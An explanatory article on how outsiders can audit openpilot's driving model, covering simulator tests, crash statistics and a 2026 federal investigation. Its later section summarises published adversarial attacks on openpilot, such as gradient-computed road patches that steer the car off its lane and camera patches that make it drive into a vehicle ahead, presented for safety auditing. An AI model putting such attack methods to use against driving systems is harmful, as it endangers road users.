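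Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped bits in the memory that holds the network's weights. They tested version 0.8.9, which is several years old, in the CARLA simulator. Random pairs of flipped bits caused no collisions, so testing only those would have made the network look very robust, but pairs selected with the help of the weights often caused collisions.

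### Third-party assessments in 2025 and 2026

The most developed scheme for outside testers comes from the University of Michigan. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), partly funded by the US Department of Transportation and the National Science Foundation, included a Driver Licensing Test. In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues published an expanded version under the same title, with the method in *Part I* and the results in *Part II*. The licensing test is now the Behavioral Competency Test, which covers 14 situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. The system fails a situation if it has a collision in any run.

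The other half, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate by importance sampling. At critical moments the simulator picks the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest risk and makes it behave dangerously more often than it would in real traffic. Each result then counts with a weight

W = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the probability of that drive in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. If real drivers make a certain dangerous cut-in once in 10,000 opportunities and the test produces it once in ten, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate stays unbiased and needs far fewer runs.

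Liu and colleagues applied both tests to Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars that operate within a limited area. It passed six of the 14 situations. In one of the situations it failed, where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, 79 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

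The laps also revealed faults that nobody was looking for. At one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around an encroaching car and then got stuck. The Michigan team reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. At a junction, Autoware stopped at a green light for a car facing a red one, because it ignored traffic lights when predicting other cars' movements.

The main drawback for an openpilot auditor is that Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and supplied the true position of every object. Autoware passed all 84 cases of the test in which a stopped vehicle partly blocked its lane, but it never had to detect the vehicle. Openpilot's driving model doesn't plan from a list of objects, so a tester can't take an equivalent shortcut and has to provide convincing images.

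The competency test's 95 per cent confidence also depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption that a system which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In their worked example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Autoware's roundabout fault is evidence against this assumption, since it occurred only when the two cars were in one particular relative position. A network that works from camera images could well be even more erratic.

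The Michigan team also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving on a track, using robotic platforms that carried a dummy car or a dummy child. They attached only a positioning receiver to the Tesla. The car passed all ten tests. If the tests were independent trials of the same kind of situation, they would rule out only a failure rate above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Liu and colleagues present the track work as a demonstration that the method is practical, which is fair. An outsider could run the same tests on a car with openpilot.

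### A recent openpilot model in reconstructed streets

The closest thing to a current simulator test of openpilot comes from *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition entry built from a recent openpilot model. Before modifying the model, the team measured how it drove in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that uses neural networks to reconstruct recorded streets so that a simulated camera can move through them. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the route. Otherwise it scores up to 1, depending on progress.

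The openpilot model averaged 0.377 and scored zero in 247 of 433 scenes. It left the road or the route in 132 of those and hit something ahead in 38. The other 77 ended in side contact or were unclassified.

These numbers would look terrible in an audit report, but they would be misleading. Many of the scenes required turns at junctions, which the model can't make, and openpilot has no route input. Gao and colleagues say that the scores of four other driving models new to AlpaSim reflect the unfamiliar simulator as much as the quality of the planning, and the same surely applies here. After the team added a route input and retrained about 5 per cent of the parameters, mostly on drives in the simulator, the average rose to 0.907.

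The connecting software also affected the score. The unchanged openpilot network scored 0.245 when the simulator's controller followed the network's planned path directly, and 0.377, about 54% higher, when the team's own layer set the speed. An auditor who reports only the score leaves out this effect.

In another simulator, HUGSIM, openpilot had the best collision score of the seven systems but by far the lowest route completion, at 22 per cent. It often slowed to a stop, which reduces the chance of a collision, so collision scores mean little without a measure of progress.

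### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can hide failures by being easier to drive in than the real world, or it can produce failures that would never happen on a road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies of the problem, calls the first result false confidence and the second false alarms. Some of the earlier work it cites found that different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that only some simulated failures recurred on a physical vehicle.

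openpilot was trained on realistic video, so game-like images may cause errors unrelated to safety. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes neural rendering, of the kind AlpaSim uses, as a way to test with realistic camera images in a closed loop. At the Michigan track, testers can instead add virtual cars to the live camera images from a real car driving on an empty course.

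More realistic images aren't enough to make a simulated test reliable. Only 61 of the 235 studies reported more than one of sensor realism, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, and Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that even reporting several doesn't show which differences change a test's result. Because openpilot's weights are public, an auditor can check more directly by reconstructing a recorded drive in the simulator, running the network on both versions, and comparing the curvature and acceleration it outputs. If the outputs differ on an ordinary stretch of road, a simulated crash there is weak evidence. If they match, the auditor can trust the simulator more, though mostly for scenes like the ones compared.

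**Traffic.** The other vehicles can follow a recording or respond to the car under test, and each choice has a cost.

| Type of test | Camera images | Other traffic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drive | Recorded | Recorded | The car's decisions change nothing |
| Replayed traffic | Generated from the car's position | Follows the recording | Nobody reacts to the car |
| Reactive simulation | Generated from the car's position | Controlled by software | Other drivers may behave unrealistically |
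| Augmented reality on a track | Real, with virtual cars added | Controlled by software | Runs in real time and needs a track |

*DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark, replays traffic to get real trajectories, although the replayed vehicles can't react to the car being tested. In AlpaSim, Gao and colleagues found that a car that stops correctly but sets off later than the original driver can be hit from behind by a replayed vehicle. Engineers in the industry have similar complaints. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 29.73 per cent of participants emphasised the lack of dynamic simulation.

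Simulated traffic that reacts to the car needs to be checked against real data. The Michigan team made its simulated drivers commit human errors, such as briefly ignoring a neighbouring car, and adjusted how often these occurred until the mix of crashes resembled local statistics. The simulated rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data. This match is reassuring, but it partly results from the fitting. It also concerns crashes between human drivers, so it doesn't establish how people behave around a car that brakes oddly.

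An auditor can make the result less dependent on any one traffic model by splitting it up:

p = Σ P(situation) × P(failure | situation)

The simulator can measure how often openpilot fails in a given situation, for example when a stopped car blocks its lane. Crash records or traffic data show how often that situation occurs. If the audit report lists the two rates separately, a reader who thinks stopped cars are ten times more common than the auditor assumed can correct the total failure rate without rerunning the simulations.

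A developer who sees the test scenarios can tune the model to them, even without meaning to. A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 runs without a failure. If a developer tries 20 such models against the same 299 scenarios and keeps the best, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent, assuming that the models fail independently. The formula for N no longer applies once someone has used the test to choose the model.

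Gao and colleagues report that they selected their final model and its settings on the same 433 scenes that produced the 0.907 result, so the competition's private test, where the model came third, is better evidence. The other cars are randomised on each Michigan lap, which makes the laps hard to memorise. Norden and colleagues recommended a search that adapts to each new version, because a static list of past failures becomes a list of problems the developer has already fixed. For openpilot, the auditor should draw new scenarios for every release and keep them private until the tests are finished.

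Norden and colleagues still regarded road testing as the gold standard, best used to confirm simulation results. Most simulated failures are too dangerous or elaborate to repeat with a real car, but a stationary car in the lane is an exception. A closed track, a soft target and a current release of openpilot are enough to test whether the result from 4.5 m/s still holds.

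## Judging the model by miles driven and crashes

A failure rate from a simulator is less reliable the less the simulator resembles real roads. Records of real driving avoid that problem, and an auditor can use them without inspecting the network or even having a copy of it. The auditor needs only the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. But serious crashes are so rare that estimating their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and for openpilot both the crash count and the mileage are uncertain.

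### How many clean miles it takes

Suppose that a system has fatal crashes at a steady rate of r per mile, and that one crash doesn't make another more or less likely. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

As with clean runs in a simulator, the record rules out any rate that would have left at most a 5 per cent chance of staying clean. The limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is where

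e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system drives n miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that its fatal crash rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one fatal crash per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without one. The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even that record would show only that the system isn't much worse than ordinary driving.

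A crash along the way raises the number of miles needed:

| Fatal crashes in the record | Miles needed to exclude a rate above 1 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

Estimating the crash rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of crashes, as it does in a simulator. Getting within 20 per cent of the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 crashes, or 9.6 billion miles at one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

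Auditors need fewer miles if they count something more common than fatal crashes, such as crashes in which an airbag deploys. They then have to assume that a system with few of these also has few fatal crashes. That assumption is plausible for many faults but risky for the one suspected here, because a driving model could avoid nearly every minor collision and still hit a stopped car at full speed.

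### A new driving model has few miles of its own

The 300 million miles also have to come from the same system, and comma.ai keeps replacing the driving model. Suppose its customers drive 100 million miles a year with openpilot, about 3,300 per car, and each model stays in use for four months. The annual mileage and the four months are both guesses. Each model would then collect 33 million miles before comma.ai replaced it. Even with no fatal crashes in those miles, the upper limit from the rule of three would be about 9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

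Throwing away all the earlier miles seems too harsh, since consecutive models probably have a lot in common. One compromise is to count each old mile as a fraction w of a new one:

effective miles = new miles + w × old miles

With 33 million new miles and 380 million old ones, all clean, the ceiling on the fatal crash rate depends mostly on w:

- If w = 0, the ceiling is 9.1 per 100 million miles.
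- If w = 0.2, it is 2.8.
- If w = 1, it is 0.7.

The crash record can't determine how much an old model's miles should count when judging a new one. Because openpilot's model weights are public, an auditor can run both models on the same recordings and compare the curvature and acceleration they output, which helps a little. Close agreement on approaches to stopped vehicles would be a reason to count the old miles more for that hazard. How much more would still be a judgement, since small differences can grow once a model is driving.

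Crash counts are also a poor way to tell whether a new release is safer than the last. Suppose one version has four serious crashes in 100 million miles and the next has one in the same distance. If the two were equally safe, the chance that the later version would have at most one of the five crashes is (1 + 5)/2⁵, or about 19 per cent, so the drop is weak evidence of an improvement.

### The federal investigation of openpilot

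The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened Preliminary Evaluation PE26007 on 21 September 2026. It covers openpilot and an estimated 30,000 devices from comma.ai's last three generations (the comma three, 3X and four). Lambert reports that NHTSA learned of the crashes from company crash reports, a consumer complaint and its own contacts with police.

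In all five crashes, a car with a comma.ai device hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". That wording covers both a perception failure, where the network never detected the vehicle, and a planning failure, where it detected the vehicle but the car kept going. If the car's own cruise control was setting the speed, the driving model may have had no control over the braking.

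The reports differ on how many of the crashes happened with openpilot running. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) says the system was powered on or engaged in all five. Lambert quotes NHTSA as having confirmed this only for "multiple crashes", which is the safer reading. Being powered on is also weak evidence that openpilot was driving, because, as 凤凰网 points out, a device can have power without controlling the car.

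Three of the crashes are public in some detail:

| When and where | Car | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Missouri | 2020 Honda Accord | Hit a vehicle ahead at about 82 mph, causing serious injuries |
| February 2026, Ascension Parish, Louisiana | 2022 Toyota RAV4 | Hit a stopped police car |
| July 2026, near Mona, Utah | 2021 Toyota Corolla | Hit a stopped car at about 56 mph |

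Two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died in the Louisiana crash. According to state police, as reported by 凤凰网, the police car was empty and stood in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. comma.ai's crash report says the device was apparently running third-party software. 凤凰网 identifies that software as FrogPilot, the fork whose Model Switcher lets drivers choose among several driving models, so knowing that the car ran FrogPilot doesn't establish which model was driving.

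In Missouri the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep, according to police and court papers that Honda cited. If so, the driver monitoring matters as much as the driving model. Investigators need to know whether it was active, whether it detected that the driver was asleep, what warnings it gave and what openpilot did when the driver didn't respond. In cars where openpilot controls the speed, it may be able to slow down. In cars where it only steers, it can do little more than sound an alarm or stop steering, which is dangerous at 80 mph.

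NHTSA plans to "evaluate system performance and safeguards", so the investigation also covers the measures meant to keep drivers attentive. Lambert reports that the agency also quotes comma.ai's marketing at length, including the promise that openpilot can drive for hours without intervention. In its small print, the company requires the driver to stay alert and ready to take over at all times.

The other two crashes are harder to trace. Lambert found four of NHTSA's five report numbers in the agency's public crash data, and only one of those four crashes was fatal. So the missing report is probably about the second fatal crash, which an auditor would most want to read about.

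comma.ai hadn't answered requests for comment when the news broke in late September. It has since gone on releasing software, including version 0.11.2 a month after the investigation opened, so many of the devices under investigation no longer run what they ran at the time of the crashes. The company's first encounter with NHTSA went differently. In 2016 the agency asked how its planned $999 device worked and what made it safe, and comma.ai dropped the product, as Reuters' *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) reported. About a month later it published openpilot's code instead.

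NHTSA uses a preliminary evaluation to gather evidence, and opening one doesn't mean it has found a defect. It then closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA upgraded its case on Tesla's Full Self-Driving. It had started from four reported crashes in poor visibility and asked whether there had been similar ones, and whether Tesla's software updates had changed the system's performance. The same two questions apply to openpilot. None of the ten investigations that NHTSA opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026 concerns comma.ai, so the agency didn't upgrade its comma.ai case in those weeks.

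### Two fatal crashes in 414.6 million miles

comma.ai counted 414.6 million miles driven as of October 2026. Dividing the two fatal crashes by that distance gives

2 / 414.6 million ≈ 0.48 per 100 million miles

The calculation should count crashes rather than deaths, because the two people who died in Louisiana were in the same car, so their deaths weren't independent.

Chance alone could easily have produced one crash or four instead of two. The 95 per cent interval for the expected number of crashes runs from 0.24, the lowest value that would produce two or more crashes at least 2.5 per cent of the time, to 7.2, the highest that would produce two or fewer at least 2.5 per cent of the time. Dividing both by 414.6 million miles gives a range of about 0.06 to 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Openpilot would be many times safer than ordinary driving at the low end of that range and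 clearly less safe at the high end.

That interval accounts only for chance. It assumes both inputs are correct, and there are good reasons to doubt them. The table changes one assumption at a time, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Assumption | Fatal crashes | Miles | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as published | 2 | 414.6 million | 0.48 | 0.06 to 1.7 |
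| One more fatal crash that NHTSA hasn't listed | 3 | 414.6 million | 0.72 | 0.15 to 2.1 |
| openpilot engaged for only half the miles | 2 | 207 million | 0.96 | 0.12 to 3.5 |
| Official software only, with forks driving 30% of the miles | 1 | 290 million | 0.34 | 0.01 to 1.9 |
| Both crashes within the latest 100 million miles | 2 | 100 million | 2.0 | 0.24 to 7.2 |

PE26007 quite likely leaves out at least one crash, because it lists only collisions with vehicles in the same lane. A car that left the road or hit a pedestrian with openpilot engaged wouldn't be on it.

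The mileage is just as doubtful. "Miles driven" might mean miles with openpilot steering or miles with the device plugged in. The total may also include devices older than the three generations under investigation, in which case the crashes and the miles come from different fleets. Choosing a period because it contains the crashes also inflates the rate, as in the last row of the table, which is the most alarming. It would be fairer to choose the period first, such as the time since a particular model's release.

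Even correct figures would need to be compared with those for people driving similar cars on similar roads without openpilot. Drivers use openpilot mainly for lane-keeping and following traffic, which suits highways, and the death rate per mile on American interstates is roughly half the rate on roads in general. The cars are also fairly new, since they need electric power steering and usually a factory cruise control that openpilot can work with.

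The human supervisor is a bigger obstacle. A crash normally requires a mistake by the system and a driver who fails to correct it:

crash rate = rate of dangerous mistakes × share the driver doesn't correct

A rate of 0.5 crashes per 100 million miles could come from a system that makes a dangerous mistake once in a million miles, with a driver who fails to catch one mistake in 200. The same rate would result from a system that makes dangerous mistakes ten times as often, with a driver who misses one in 2,000. Auditors can't tell from the crash record which is the case, although that is mostly what an audit of the driving model is meant to find out.

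The two factors also affect each other, because a system that drives well for months gives its owner less reason to watch the road. The share of uncorrected mistakes may therefore rise as mistakes become rarer. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates serious transport accidents, found this kind of overreliance in two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es that hit stationary vehicles at highway speed (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, NTSB, 2026). The openpilot crashes were similar, which suggests that a fault peculiar to comma.ai's model isn't the only possible explanation. The model may still be at fault, because it could share a dangerous weakness with other systems.

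An auditor therefore can't tell from the 414.6 million miles whether openpilot is safer or more dangerous than an unassisted driver. The five crashes are more useful because they all involved stopped cars, which gives the auditor a specific situation to test. A handful of well-documented failures can refute a claim that the system handles that situation reliably. But NHTSA grouped the crashes because they involved stopped cars, so they can't show that openpilot hits stopped cars unusually often.

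### How a crash gets into the federal record

Most of the public data on these crashes comes from a Standing General Order that NHTSA issued in June 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or self-driving systems. As NHTSA described the rule for Level 2 systems in 2022, companies had to report a crash if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA has since amended the order and simplified the reporting requirements.

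At 30 m/s a car travels 900 metres in 30 seconds, so the rule includes crashes in which the driver had switched the system off well before the impact. This is sensible because a system can create a dangerous situation and then hand it to the driver. But it means that a report doesn't prove the system was in control at impact.

Missing reports are the larger problem, because a company can only report what it knows. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of the first fatal BlueCruise crash, in San Antonio, two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second, in Philadelphia, a month later when NTSB investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars, but it hadn't designed that system to send crash data.

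Police reports don't fill the gap, because a count based on them alone can miss crashes in which driver assistance was on. In April 2025 a Tesla left Interstate 35 in Missouri and hit a guardrail, killing the driver. State troopers recorded that the car "went off the road". Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* found that Tesla's report to NHTSA listed the driver-assistance system as engaged. Electrek also matched police accounts of other fatal crashes to Tesla's reports, including one in Alabama where the police account didn't mention driver assistance.

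Crashes are harder to count when the driving system is an add-on device. A police officer may mistake a comma.ai device for a dashcam, and Toyota or Honda has little reason to suspect that an owner fitted one. Comma.ai itself may never hear of a crash if the device was offline or destroyed.

The public files contain errors and gaps. NHTSA says companies have reported Level 2 systems as self-driving and self-driving systems as Level 2, and it is working with them to correct the entries. *Latest Investigation News*, a page on the consumer site CarComplaints, covers a federal inquiry into why Tesla filed reports later than the required five days. According to NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*, a report that the robotaxi company Zoox filed in February 2023 was missing from that month's data because of a system fault. An auditor who can't find the fifth openpilot report should ask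 NHTSA for it rather than assume that someone is hiding it.

### What open code adds, and what forks take away

openpilot has one real advantage over most driver-assistance systems after a crash. The car's owner, or a lawyer acting for a victim with access to the recordings, can read them without waiting for comma.ai, because the code that writes them is public. A surviving log should answer most of the questions that decide what a crash is evidence of:

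- Was openpilot engaged, and was it controlling the speed or only the steering?
- Which release and which driving model were running?
- What acceleration did the model request in the last few seconds?
- What did the driver monitoring detect, and when did it warn the driver?
- When did the driver touch the brake or the steering wheel?

If openpilot controlled the speed in the Utah crash, the last four seconds of the log would show whether it commanded braking in time. A car at 56 mph (25 m/s) needs about 90 metres to stop within openpilot's braking limit, and at that speed it covers 90 metres in 3.6 seconds. The safety layer can't have added braking, because it only blocks commands. In the Tesla cases, by contrast, Electrek had to match news reports with filings that Tesla had partly redacted.

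The speed question needs care even on supported cars. In *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, Castillo (2026) recalls early reports from Rivian owners that openpilot relied on the carmaker's radar to keep its distance, but hadn't confirmed whether current versions still do. An auditor can check this in the code for any official release, then confirm it in the log.

Forks undo much of this advantage. Two devices that look identical can run different driving models, different rules for following distance and different driver monitoring. Without the log or the device, an investigator may be unable to tell which software was running. 凤凰网 notes that responsibility may depend on this. A fault in something the fork added would suggest that its developers are responsible, while a fault in an inherited driving model or inherited safety code would suggest comma.ai is.

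comma.ai's penalty for unsafe forks has an awkward side effect as well. It bans them from its servers, so the devices most likely to have weakened safeguards are also the least likely to leave it any recordings. Their crashes may still reach NHTSA through the police, while their miles go uncounted.

An auditor who leaves fork crashes out of the total should leave out the fork miles too. If forks drove 30 per cent of the 414.6 million miles, and forks and official software had one fatal crash each, their rates would be about 0.8 and 0.34 per 100 million miles. With so few crashes, the uncertainty is much larger than the difference. A better practice is to sort crashes by whether the car was running official software, a fork with an official driving model, or a fork with some other model, and to keep a fourth group for crashes nobody can classify. The auditor can then publish the rate with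 and without the unclassified crashes.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has much better data to analyse. It owns the cars, so it knows how far they went and is likely to hear of every crash. Nobody sits behind the wheel to correct mistakes. Outsiders can download its mileage and a list of crashes. Waymo counted 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 and reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than it estimated for human drivers in the same places.

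Even 127 million miles is too short a distance to draw firm conclusions about deaths. With no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 3/127 million, or 2.4 per 100 million miles. Waymo therefore bases its comparisons on injuries and airbag deployments, which happen often enough to measure.

The federal data on Waymo is also more detailed than anything available for openpilot. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, a third-party tracker, lists January 2026 reports of Waymo cars in crashes at 2 and 5 mph. Reports of such minor crashes help reveal a change in driving early. Companies don't have to report crashes this minor for Level 2 driver-assistance systems, so raw crash counts for those systems and Waymo can't be meaningfully compared.

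Critics can fairly object that Waymo calculates its own human benchmark. The result depends on how the company matches human driving data to the streets its cars use and how it adjusts for minor crashes that people never report. The published mileage lets others redo the comparison with a different benchmark, which nobody can do for openpilot. Waymo's total also combines many software versions, a weakness it shares with comma.ai's.

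A fleet can have a good crash record and still have a systematic fault. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company filed a recall in December 2025. NHTSA says Waymo had finished installing the software repair on 17 November 2025, yet most of the incidents identified in the agency's investigation happened after that date. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate.

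Passing a school bus seldom causes a collision, so someone who looked only at crash rates would have missed the fault. The count of later incidents should also be compared with the number of buses encountered, because Waymo's cars may have encountered more buses after the repair than before it. People may also have been watching more closely. But if the repair had worked as intended, there should have been very few incidents. If comma.ai announces a fix for how its model handles stopped vehicles, an auditor should likewise count failures per approach before and after the fix.

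### Road and track tests

Independent testers need far fewer miles if they measure common events or create the hazard themselves. In 2025 the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove five cars with driver assistance through heavy Los Angeles traffic for about 340 miles. It recorded a notable error roughly every 3 miles, and in most cases the driver had to step in. That is more than 100 events, enough to estimate the average rate to within about 20 per cent. Measuring the rate of fatal crashes as precisely would take billions of miles.

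The AAA's figure measures the dangerous mistakes in the supervision formula, which crash records don't show. It doesn't translate directly into crashes, since most of the errors were probably easy to correct. It also comes from five cars in one city's traffic, so it is weak evidence about highway driving at night.

In July 2025, Dongchedi, a Chinese car website, tested 36 car models with driver assistance in six staged hazards on a closed stretch of highway, some of them with stationary obstacles. No model passed all six. Each car made only about one run per hazard, so a pass is weak evidence and the ranking of the cars is weaker still, but the failures show that the problem was widespread.

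Neither test included openpilot. According to 凤凰网, Consumer Reports rated comma.ai's earlier device, the comma two, highly in 2020. The driving model has been replaced several times since then. The rating also covered more than the driving itself, including how well each system kept the driver engaged.

A track test of the 2022 simulation result on stationary cars would need a car in which openpilot controls the speed. The rule of three applies to approaches as well as to miles. After 30 clean approaches to a stopped target, the tester could exclude a failure rate above 10 per cent, which is a low standard. To support the claim that a release brakes for stopped vehicles in at least 99.9 per cent of approaches, the tester would need about 3,000 clean runs. At three minutes each, that is 150 hours on the track for one model, one car and one kind of target. The tester would have to start again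 when comma.ai changed the weights.

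## Examining the network itself

After 3,000 track runs against one target without a failure, a tester still has little idea which target to try next. Someone with the network's weights can narrow the search by calculating how each pixel affects the steering, tracing the network's internal activity through a crash video, and sometimes proving that a whole range of images is harmless. An auditor without the weights loses whatever these methods add to black-box testing. Researchers have measured some of that loss using openpilot, whose weights are public.

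### Searching with gradients

Random noise is a poor way to find inputs that make a network fail, because most of it has no effect on what the network computes. With a gradient, a tester can calculate which pixels matter and which way to change them. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested both methods on openpilot's estimate of the distance to the car ahead, changing only the part of the image around that car. The estimate held up fairly well against random changes, but one gradient-based search produced errors of about 30 metres at the closest range and about 7 metres further away. A tester who had used only random noise would have concluded that the network was robust. Zhao and colleagues' bit-flip tests followed the same pattern.

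The best-known study of this kind on openpilot, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), tested a now outdated version that still steered by lane lines. The team computed grey patterns that looked like dirt on a patch of road surface and evaluated them in 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives. The patterns took the car out of its lane in more than 97.5 per cent of cases, in 0.9 seconds on average, well under the 2.5 seconds the team assumed a driver needs to react. The commands stayed within openpilot's limit on how fast the steering angle may change, so limits of that kind don't prevent this failure.

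The same team also tried a search that needed no gradients. They drew white lines across the patch area, testing every combination of end points on a grid:

| Length of the patch | Computed pattern succeeded | Best white line succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 83% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 54% |

This is a useful measure of what the weights add to a search, but it slightly overstates their contribution because the computed pattern could vary over the whole patch and was not limited to a line.

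In a simulator, openpilot 0.6.6 hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions. The evidence from real hardware is more fragmented, because nobody drove a full-size car over a real patch. The team pointed openpilot's camera at a printed road at 1:12 scale, where the patch produced a steering angle of 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 they had calculated. In a separate test, they drove a Toyota Camry at 28 mph and fed false lane lines straight into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes in all ten runs with the false lines and in none of the ten runs without them. The Camry's own emergency braking never triggered.

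Current versions don't steer by lane lines, so none of these percentages apply to them. In 2020, the team couldn't compute gradients through the conventional code between the lane lines and the steering, so its search had to aim at bending the detected lines rather than changing the steering directly. The current policy network outputs the curvature itself, so an auditor can now compute gradients from the steering command back to the pixels.

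Later work examined how openpilot responds to the car ahead. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes a trial with a real car and a dummy vehicle made of PVC pipe. openpilot followed the dummy safely at about 5 mph. When the researchers activated a patch in the camera images, the car drove into the dummy.

A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on newer end-to-end planners. One planner's rate of unsafe time-to-collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent. Another, GTRS-Dense, barely changed, but it did much worse when the researchers could alter the image digitally. The study attributes the good result to the restrictions on the patch, not to general robustness. An audit report should therefore name the search method and the changes it allowed.

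These studies are also about sabotage, and nothing suggests that anyone sabotaged the roads in the five crashes. An auditor can restrict the same mathematical search to glare, dirt and shadows, but the resulting list of bad cases still gives no failure rate. It also helps to run the unaltered scenes first. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, openpilot crashed without any patch when the car ahead braked abruptly on a curve. It also lost sight of a car about 2 metres ahead.

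### What a substitute model recovers

If the weights are secret, an auditor can search for inputs that mislead a substitute model and then try them on the real system. How well this works depends on how similar the two models are.

- *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) found that inputs made for one steering network seldom misled others. One of the more transferable methods succeeded 9.8 per cent of the time on a second network and 2.6 per cent on a third.
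- Sato and colleagues tried their patches across three versions of openpilot's lane model with quite different designs, and on average 63 per cent carried over.
- *Beyond Crash* (2026) found that patches worked about as well on a related model as they did when the attacker had the target's own weights. The two models were variants of one design and shared the same type of image-processing network.

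Keeping the model secret is therefore weak protection against an attacker who has a closely related model, such as an earlier release. An auditor without one should expect results nearer the low end, and will also miss any fault in the real model that the substitute lacks.

Chen and colleagues built the most thorough substitute for openpilot's network, in 2022. Their public video came to about 0.2 per cent of what comma.ai said it had used. They trained on four fifths of it and tested on the rest:

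| Distance ahead | Average error, copy | Average error, original | Within 0.5 m, copy | Within 0.5 m, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 0.45 m | 0.44 m | 91% | 80% |
| 10–20 m | 1.2 m | 1.5 m | 59% | 18% |
| 20–30 m | 1.6 m | 2.3 m | 38% | 3% |
| 30–50 m | 2.3 m | 3.4 m | 23% | 0.3% |
| Over 50 m | 7.4 m | 11.1 m | 3% | 0.01% |

The copy looks better than the original at almost every distance, but the test favored it because its training and test video came from the same California highway, while comma.ai had trained the original for a far wider range of roads. The copy's paths were also much rougher, as the jerk figures showed.

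Tests on the city dataset, nuScenes, give a fairer measure of how much the weights help. Chen and colleagues trained one network there from scratch and gave comma.ai's network further training on the same data. Over the first 10 metres, the network trained from scratch was off by 2.02 metres on average, and the one that started from comma.ai's weights by 1.39 metres, 31 per cent less. Beyond 30 metres, the errors were nearly equal, at 6.5 and 6.3 metres respectively. Chen and colleagues didn't consider the benefit significant.

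The bigger loss was in what the copy could output at all. The original produced 6,609 numbers per step, including lane lines, road edges, and the position and speed of cars ahead. The copy produced five candidate paths, each with 33 points in three dimensions and a confidence value:

5 × (33 × 3 + 1) = 500 numbers

The team had labels only for the path, so their copy of the model predicts nothing else. To test it on comma.ai's device, they had to run the original model alongside it and replace only the path, while the software made predictions but didn't control the car. Because the copy has no output for cars ahead, it can't help an auditor find out whether openpilot detected a stopped car.

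Even this copy was easier to make because the team could read the network's structure from the published file. With a locked model, they would have had to guess that too. But an auditor who can query a model can record its answers and train a copy on them. Those answers might have supplied the missing labels for cars ahead.

### Reading the internal activity

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. A **probe** is a small model trained to read one fact from those numbers, such as whether there is a car ahead. An **attribution map** colours the camera image by how much each part contributed to an output. **Learned features** come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the internal numbers x as a list z in which only a few entries are active, then rebuilds x from that list:

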